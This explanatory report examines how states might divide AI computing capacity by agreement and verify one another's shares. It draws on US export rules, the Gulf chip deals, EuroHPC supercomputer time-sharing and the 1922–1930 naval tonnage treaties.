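# Agreements that divide AI computing capacity among states, and how they could be verified

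## What states would be dividing, and where things stand

An apportionment agreement fixes how much AI computing capacity each state may hold, build or use. Rival states have not signed one. Treaties and cartels have long given each member its own quota of warships, tanks or barrels of oil. Parts of the idea already exist in AI computing, where chip-exporting states limit what others may buy and groups of states share data centres.

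The parties would divide compute, which is the computing capacity of AI chips. They could divide either the stock of hardware or the calculations it performs.

### Chips, data centres and what they do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. A single chip does little alone, so companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. It puts worldwide spending on data centres this year at almost $1 trillion. It also estimates that a typical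 project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 in Germany, so a state cannot double its capacity in a month by building data centres.

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count misleads. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures a stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chinese buyers got roughly 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US export rules. These come to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article from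 a newsletter on China and technology.

The hardware is used for both development (training models and running research experiments) and deployment (running finished models for users). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that uses the most computing power, after which many copies of the finished model can run at once. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a limit on chips restricts both, though not necessarily equally. The H20 is slow compared with the H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better at serving users because it moves data in and out of memory so quickly.

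The other ingredients of AI would be harder to divide by treaty because data, algorithms and trained models are files. Anyone who obtains a copy has the whole thing, and the original owner loses nothing that an inspector could notice. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. An owner can physically keep other people away from a chip. Computing power can be measured and compared. Finally, very few firms make the hardware. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

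These reasons don't all hold equally well. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is fair for chips whose owner allows inspection, but it has not been true so far for a rival's chips assessed from abroad, as the estimates of China's compute show.

A count of chips also leaves out how well people use them. Better algorithms and data get more from the same hardware, so a fixed ceiling on chips probably limits capability less each year. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The comparison is limited because it covers only some benchmarks, and parameters are not the same as compute. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models, for instance in military applications,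 could be dangerous while needing little compute. They would exempt small-scale computing from controls, so an apportionment agreement with the same exemption would not cover such models.

### Who has how much

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. The ChinaTalk article uses a total of 20 million from Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated in October that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so both figures must be well out of date by December 2026.

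The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity on every measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents the newest estimate, from 27 October 2026, which uses customs records and Chinese production data to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. A Taiwanese news report on the data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that customs records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The American share of each year's new compute rose from 60–63 per cent in 2022–2024 to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the summary of Epoch AI's data in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter.

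China comes second, but estimates of its capacity differ, mostly because they measure different things. An older Epoch AI dataset compares the performance of chip clusters by the country they are in. ChinaTalk tried to count all the computing capacity that Chinese organisations can use, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's position, uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership and expresses capacity in gigawatts of power.

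| Measure | Date | United States | China | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute acquired since 2022, from customs and production data | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Number of AI chips, regardless of speed | October 2026 | not given | about 18% | 何 |
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Compute within reach, including rented and smuggled chips | April 2026 | not given | about an eighth | ChinaTalk |
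| Chips owned, in gigawatts | undated | not given | about 11% | Europe 2031 |

The gap between 18 and 10 per cent is the easiest to explain, and arises because China relies more on slower chips. The table's 15 and 10 per cent figures are not evidence of a decline, because they come from datasets that cover different things. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, cautions that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds.

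The width of the ranges is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to write a number into a treaty. ChinaTalk's central estimate for China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Smuggling accounts for part of the spread. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute China has. Rented capacity is the other large unknown. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that forecast came out before Washington tightened its rules on remote access in November.

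Subtracting the American and Chinese shares from Epoch AI's total leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The European Union had less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India's share at 1.6 per cent in a Hindi-language explainer, but does not name a source.

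The gap in computing capacity between the United States and China may well widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Speaking of a state's compute is a simplification, because companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of the chips they used in early 2026, also according to Epoch AI. The users of a machine may also be in a different state from the machine itself, since, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many systems are open to customers anywhere through the cloud. If a Chinese firm rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, for example,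 an agreement would need an attribution rule to decide whether those chips count against the share of Malaysia, the United States or China.

### The forms a division can take

Take two states, one with 12 million H100-equivalents and the other with 2 million. An agreement could divide capacity between them in several ways:

- Under equal ceilings both states get the same absolute limit, say 5 million, so the larger holder must retire 7 million and the smaller may add 3 million.
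- Under unequal ceilings each state gets its own limit, for example 12 million and 4 million.
- A fixed ratio lets the larger holder have, say, three times as much as the smaller, however far the total grows.
- Quotas on new capacity leave existing stocks alone and restrict how much each state may add in a year.
- With shares in a common facility, states pay for a data centre together and each receives an agreed part of its computing time.
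- With a supplier's allotments, a state that controls the supply of chips decides how many each buyer may have, and the buyers need not agree on anything among themselves.
- Proportional cuts take the same percentage from everyone, so that a cut by half leaves 6 million and 1 million.

Designers can combine these. A pair of unequal ceilings might come with a quota on yearly growth, for instance.

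A uniform limit on the size of training runs forbids anyone to train a model with more than a certain number of calculations, but it does not assign states shares of computing capacity. A state with six times as many chips as another can still carry out six times as many permitted runs at once, and can serve far more users with the resulting models. Sastry and colleagues list a similar option, a physical limit on how many chips can work together over a network, which restricts the size of any single system but not a state's total capacity.

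### How the parties could check one another

Verification is how parties judge whether the others are complying. It normally starts with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists all its chips and sites. Each party then reports changes. An international registry of AI chips and compulsory reporting by cloud companies, both among the options in Sastry and colleagues' survey, would supply material for these lists. In an inspection, the other parties or an international body send people or instruments into the declared sites to compare the list with what is there. To find undeclared capacity, meaning chips or data centres that a party has left off its list, the parties depend largely on observation from outside.

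Outsiders already observe a good deal without any treaty. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to size a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing equipment and about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The images showed where data centres had replaced villages, but they needed Huawei's own documentation about its servers to conclude that much of the campus specialises in AI.

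In trade records for 2024–25, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a mismatch can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

ChinaTalk's pair of estimates is perhaps the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can measure a country's AI computing capacity. One author added up every route by which China could have obtained chips. Another, working independently, inferred the total from what Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers the number reliable only to within an order of magnitude. If China had accepted a ceiling of 3 million, neither method could have shown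 whether it was complying.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about dividing compute. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to official statements in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Public statements did not specify who would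 staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the two countries' AI dialogue, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, whose account was relayed by Rediff (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said that both leaders want regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). None of these accounts includes a number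 of chips, a limit on computing capacity or a verification procedure. The two governments had planned another session of the dialogue for 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place.

Outside the dialogue, the United States is organising its partners. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration with nine other countries on protecting AI supply chains, in which the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

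Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thought Trump could approve talks more easily because he was confident in the American lead. An agreement to divide computing capacity between the United States and China would have to specify the size of that lead, which the United States may be unwilling to do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to slow its own development. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and the implicit one was that a larger lead is always better.

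## Arrangements that already divide AI capacity by number

European states have negotiated shares in supercomputers that they buy together. The United States, home to the firms that design most AI chips, has set limits for foreign buyers three times: through a worldwide system of caps in January 2025, deals with Gulf states from May 2025, and a ratio for sales to China in January 2026. The Gulf states negotiated their terms, but the worldwide caps and the China ratio were US regulations that the affected countries did not sign.

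### Time on European supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a public body through which the European Union and participating states buy and run supercomputers. Its legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. The members divide access time, the hours of computing that their researchers and companies get on each machine. Each machine's chips stay in one place under one operator.

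The European Union gets a share of each machine's time proportional to its share of the cost, up to half on the largest machines. The states that co-fund the machine divide the rest among themselves.

The funders of LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, share its computing time according to what they paid. The European Union paid about half of the roughly €200 million cost and controls half of the time. A consortium of about ten countries, led by Finland and including Norway and Switzerland from outside the Union, paid the other half and splits the remaining time in proportion to each country's contribution. A country that contributed €10 million would get about 5 per cent of the total computing time.

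These shares are very easy to check. Users submit their jobs to scheduling software, which records how many processors each job occupies and for how long, and deducts the hours from the user's allowance. A country that has used up its time cannot secretly take more without the operator's help. The operator must also give EuroHPC an annual audit report with data on who used the machine.

All of this relies on the operator's honesty. Finland has physical control of LUMI and could in principle favour its own users or shut the others out. Its partners presumably don't worry much about that, but if the United States and China shared a machine hosted by one of them, the other would.

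LUMI has divided its time this way since it opened in 2022. It is still a weak precedent for national ceilings, because a share in LUMI does not limit what Finland or Poland may build at home. Members also have little to gain from cheating, because LUMI's roughly 12,000 older AMD processors are equivalent to only a few thousand H100s.

In 2024 the Union added AI factories to EuroHPC. Each combines a supercomputer designed for AI with a data centre, dedicated access and support for people who develop models. This made start-ups and other companies a main group of users alongside academic researchers, but computing time was still tied to financial contributions.

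That link is weaker for gigafactories, which are much larger sites, because private firms invest in them alongside the public. EuroHPC's existing rules were not designed for such investment, so the Commission proposed an amendment in 2025. Member states were still revising it that September, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), and the current consolidated regulation dates from 20 January 2026. The plan was to open the sites to researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry across the Union, under specific access conditions. But a company that has paid for most of a machine will want most of its computing time, so public contributions can buy the states only part of that time. Calculating national shares in a gigafactory would therefore require the company's contract as well as the list of public contributions.

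### The worldwide caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other states could expect to be refused. Every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, faced a numerical limit on the chips it could buy.

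BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limits are easy to convert into H100-equivalents.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
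| The same, if the government gives security assurances | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

Every country in the middle group got the same basic allocation whatever its size, so India could obtain no more chips through ordinary licences than Malta could. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the allocation at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which had to last three years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site alone had twice that many chips, and they were faster.

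The allocation limited a country's total chips much less than it appears to. BIS counted only chips that it licensed individually, so small orders were excluded. A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" with its own allowance, which did not count against the country's allocation. Several such companies could operate in one country. With three of them at the 2027 limit, a country with a basic allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents could have reached about a million.

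BIS said it set the companies' allowances by estimating how large a cluster the most advanced models would need over the next three years, then placing the limits about 12 months, or one generation of chips, behind that. The aim was to keep each buyer a fixed time behind the frontier rather than to divide a total, so the right number of chips depended on a forecast of how fast the frontier would move. BIS did not commit to limits beyond 2027 and planned to review the numbers every year.

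Large cloud companies from the favoured group faced separate percentage limits. Once validated, such a company could build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment, but it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with 2 million H100-equivalents would have needed to keep at least 1 million at home. It could have placed up to 500,000 outside the favoured group, with at most 140,000 in any one country, such as India.

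These percentages would have kept most of each American company's AI computing capacity in the United States, however fast the company grew. They would not have fixed any country's total capacity, since India's, for example, would have depended on how many companies operated there and how large they were.

The middle group could still use American models over the internet, as BIS placed no new restrictions on that use. BIS did require licences, with exemptions, to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without a control like this, a developer could train a model on a large American cluster and send a copy abroad.

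BIS would have checked the allocations largely by adding up paperwork. Exporters had to attach purchase orders to their licence applications, and BIS planned to total the licensed TPP for each country and publish the running figures. BIS defined the allocation as an installed base, so chips that broke or left the country would no longer count, but licences record only what a seller may ship, not what is running in a data centre a year later. BIS also started the count at zero in January 2025, which excluded chips that a country already owned. Smuggled chips would also have gone uncounted.

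The method was never used, because the new administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of it. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

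The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). But BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or similar destinations, wherever those companies operate. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains that the controls on these companies survived the rule's withdrawal because they are older than the rule.

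A supplier can create or drop caps quickly because nobody else has to agree. A country that had planned its data centres around an allocation of 50,000 chips would have had no recourse if the supplier dropped the caps.

### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. In the week that the United States withdrew the rule, President Trump visited the region and announced much larger arrangements with both countries.

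Under the Emirati deal, G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, would receive 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year, according to *AI Arrives in the Middle East* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. G42 would reportedly keep 100,000 of them (20 per cent), and American companies would get the rest. The deal would reportedly run until 2027 and could be extended to 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. Under the Diffusion Rule, the whole country's basic allocation for three years had been about a tenth of what the deal would provide in one.

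The quota of 500,000 chips a year was probably never a commitment. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* reported that the White House and State Department had not specified any chips, and that the number came from reports by Reuters and others. The governments did announce a joint working group to monitor progress and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Fast Company Middle East reported an estimate by Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, that the campus could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is five times the rumoured annual quota.

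Fast Company Middle East reported that the Emirates also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. This is a rough matching formula, under which each megawatt in Abu Dhabi should come with at least one in America. It is unclear whether anyone is tracking whether it does.

The first official numbers were far smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. This was about a third of what G42 would have received in a year under the reported split. The word "equivalent" ties the limit to the GB300's performance, so a buyer can't fill the quota with 35,000 faster chips.

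The United States attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals and said that BIS would monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The safeguards in the Emirates are called a "Regulated Technology Environment", which the two countries oversee jointly according to *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (Khaleej Times, 2026). BIS also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. These descriptions are so general that it is hard to tell whether anyone counts the chips inside the data centres after delivery.

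Deliveries have lagged behind the announcements. In May 2026, a year after the deal, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said a first batch of chips had arrived, but The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) does not report how many it contained. Accounts of the campus also differ. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises a first 500 megawatts in 2026, while EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were still pending in late October.

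Humain was quicker. It received its first Nvidia chips near the end of 2025, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. TelecomTV's 2026 article *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain had both Nvidia and AMD systems serving customers by then.

Humain's plans far exceed the 35,000 chips it has approval for. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, while Zawya cited a plan for up to 600,000 in three. In October 2026, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of computing capacity, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that only 14 of the 84 megawatts were due to start arriving in 2026, and that 50 are for an unnamed American customer.

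By then the United States had removed the limits on the Emirates. Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies and listed American AI companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the two companies as G42 and its affiliate Core42. Other buyers there still need a licence.

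The Emirates had fought alongside the United States against Iran, and an American official said this had shown it to be a reliable ally, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Compute had little to do with the decision. According to the report, the decision was likely to face scrutiny because the Emirati national security adviser, who controls G42, is a major business partner of the Trump family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

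G42's and Core42's status expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or successfully apply to keep it. G42 plans to become one, with mostly American investors, according to the Hindustan Times report. Its chips in the Emirates would then belong to an American firm. The Emirates' share would stay the same if chips were attributed by location, but would lose all of G42's chips if they were attributed by owner. The reported 20–80 split raises the same problem on a larger scale, since a quota of 500,000 chips could count as 500,000 for the Emirates by location or 100,000 by owner.

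Qatar got a similar split in November 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 300,000 advanced chips, with up to 200,000 for American companies' data centres in Qatar and the rest for the state-owned company QAI. QAI's share is at least a third, compared with a reported fifth for G42. No public formula explains the difference, or why Qatar's first approval was more than eight times the size of its neighbours'.

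The Gulf system worked best for checking shares while licences stated a number of chips. A licence for 35,000 chips gives the exporter, the buyer and BIS one figure to compare each delivery against, and American law binds the seller. Approved buyers in the Emirates now have no maximum, so that comparison is no longer possible for them. BIS expected its July change to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year for all kinds of goods, each of which would have recorded the buyer and the goods requested.

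### The ratio for H200 sales to China

China is the only rival among these four cases. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to sell it advanced AI chips. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the arrangement President Trump announced in December 2025 would also give the US government a 25 per cent payment on the sales.

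The volume limit caps each product's exports to China and Macau, measured in total processing performance, at 50 per cent of what American customers have received for use in the United States between the product's launch and the date of the licence application. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers may have up to 500,000. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers.

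One might take this for a rule that keeps China's compute at or below half of America's. It is not, because the ratio applies to sales of one product and each country's stock contains a great deal else. China's stock grows relative to America's whenever

new Chinese chips ÷ new American chips > existing Chinese stock ÷ existing American stock,

with everything in H100-equivalents. Take the two states from the earlier example, with 12 million and 2 million, a ratio of six to one. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and so counts as one.

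The ratio can rise or fall while exporters comply with the 50 per cent limit. Suppose that 2 million of the American chips are H200s bought since launch. China may then import 1 million at once, which raises its total to 3 million and lowers the ratio to four to one, although American companies have not bought any more chips. If American companies next buy 6 million H100-equivalents of newer chips that China may not have, the ratio returns to six to one. If they buy 2 million more H200s instead, China may import another million, and the ratio falls to 3.5 to one.

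The stocks would stay within two to one only if both countries had started from nothing, bought no other chips and retired theirs at the same rate. China also has Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, none of which count towards the 50 per cent limit. A separate American rule of November 2026 restricts the rentals. The American total leaves out chips that American companies install in Abu Dhabi or elsewhere overseas. Each product also has its own ratio, so sales of AMD's MI325X would be additional to those of the H200.

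BIS relies on the exporter for the count. The exporter reports how many units it has shipped in the United States and supplies evidence that its Chinese sales stay below half, and BIS confirms the figures by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. This is probably workable because few companies make AI chips and all of them keep sales records. A server company that resells Nvidia's chips would need Nvidia's totals to supply the same evidence.

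An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before export, to guard against sellers passing off a better chip as an H200. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no faster than the application states, but it does not check how many are sold.

BIS knows less about what happens after the chips arrive. Applicants have to describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens customers, list intended remote users in China and several other countries, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. This information comes largely from the Chinese buyer, through an exporter who wants the sale. The new policy also applies only to chips that end up in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume that it should refuse the licence, so legal sales send the chips where American officials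 have the least chance of seeing them.

China seems to have shown little interest in the H200 at first. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS posted the rule, noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the chip. It is unclear how many China has bought since. Epoch AI estimates that the American share of new compute kept rising in the first half of 2026, so any H200s that reached China were too few to stop the gap from widening. If sales have stayed low, the 50 per cent limit is not what kept them low, and BIS has not yet had to prove that it could catch an exporter who exceeded it.

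## Earlier treaties that fixed national shares

The United States could set its worldwide caps and the China ratio alone, but states that build their own warships or pump their own oil have had to bargain with one another. They did so in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, whose members have had output quotas since 1982. The naval limits lasted until the end of 1936. Russia stopped accepting inspections under the European treaty in 2007, and OPEC's members are still arguing over their quotas for 2027.

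### Warship tonnage, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that set each country's maximum tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. The text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States.

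| Power | Capital ships kept at first, tons | Final limit on capital ships, tons | Limit on aircraft carriers, tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The final limits put the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.7 each. The treaty named the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep, and their fleets would reach the final limits gradually, as these ships turned 20 and new ones replaced them. The list was about as easy to check as a baseline declaration can be, because it covered only 70 named ships, all of them very large. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a new capital ship until November 1931.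 The owner of a ship that was not on the list had six months to make it unfit for war, which included removing its guns and fire-control instruments, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

Japan had reasons to accept three fifths of the American tonnage. Its chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later commanded the Japanese fleet, believed Japan could never outbuild the United States. The encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him on the ratio: "it is a treaty to restrict the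 other parties". Other Japanese officers considered the ratio humiliating, and their view had prevailed by 1934.

Any limit in tons needs a rule for what is on board when the ship is weighed. The parties chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete, crewed and ready for sea with its ammunition, food and fresh water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, notes that no ship was ever in this condition. The definition was a compromise between navies with different needs. American ships had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones operated mostly in the Mediterranean, so a limit that included fuel would have left the Americans less weight for guns and armour. According to Naval Gazing, an American ship would still have been weaker than an Italian one of equal standard displacement, but by much less than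 if fuel had counted.

The definition applied only to new ships, and existing ones kept their old national ratings. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to each old ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. Japan could therefore add up to 30,000 tons across its ten ships, about the weight of another battleship, though none of it could be used for guns.

The biggest gap in the Washington Naval Treaty was that it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. France had asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what it got, and concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept less, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*. The treaty did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. These limits soon became the standard design, as all five powers built cruisers right at both of them, larger than most cruisers of the First World War.

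In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan closed much of this gap by agreeing on total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also adjusted the shares, giving Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. France and Italy did not accept these totals. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to ships of any displacement. The 1922 definition had excluded carriers of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan had begun building one of about 8,000 tons.

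Neither treaty provided for inspections. A power that replaced a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others when it laid the keel and completed the new ship, and give the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught. Foreign naval attachés could count large ships and estimate their length, but draught is hard to judge from a quay. A cruiser 190 metres long and 20 metres wide would float only about half a metre deeper with an extra 1,300 tons, or 13 per cent of the limit. Naval Gazing describes extensive cheating on tonnage and calls Japan's Mogami class probably the worst case. Japan built these ships with 6-inch guns, which put them in the light cruiser category, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the limits ended.

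The parties could see roughly how many ships each had, but not how heavy they were. This was probably tolerable while the cheating stayed small. A navy 10 per cent over its tonnage limit would not win a war because of the excess, and building an extra battleship in secret was close to impossible.

Japan ended the system openly in December 1934 by giving the two years' notice that the treaty required, which released all five powers at the end of 1936. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the treaty had merely reorganised the competition in favour of the party willing to leave, because the others had designed their navies around the limits. This is partly right, since British and American battleships had to fit a 35,000-ton limit while Japan was planning the Yamato, of more than 60,000 tons. But the others had two years' warning,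 and the United States had chosen to stay below its own limits for most of the treaty's life, so it might well have had no larger a fleet in 1934 without a treaty.

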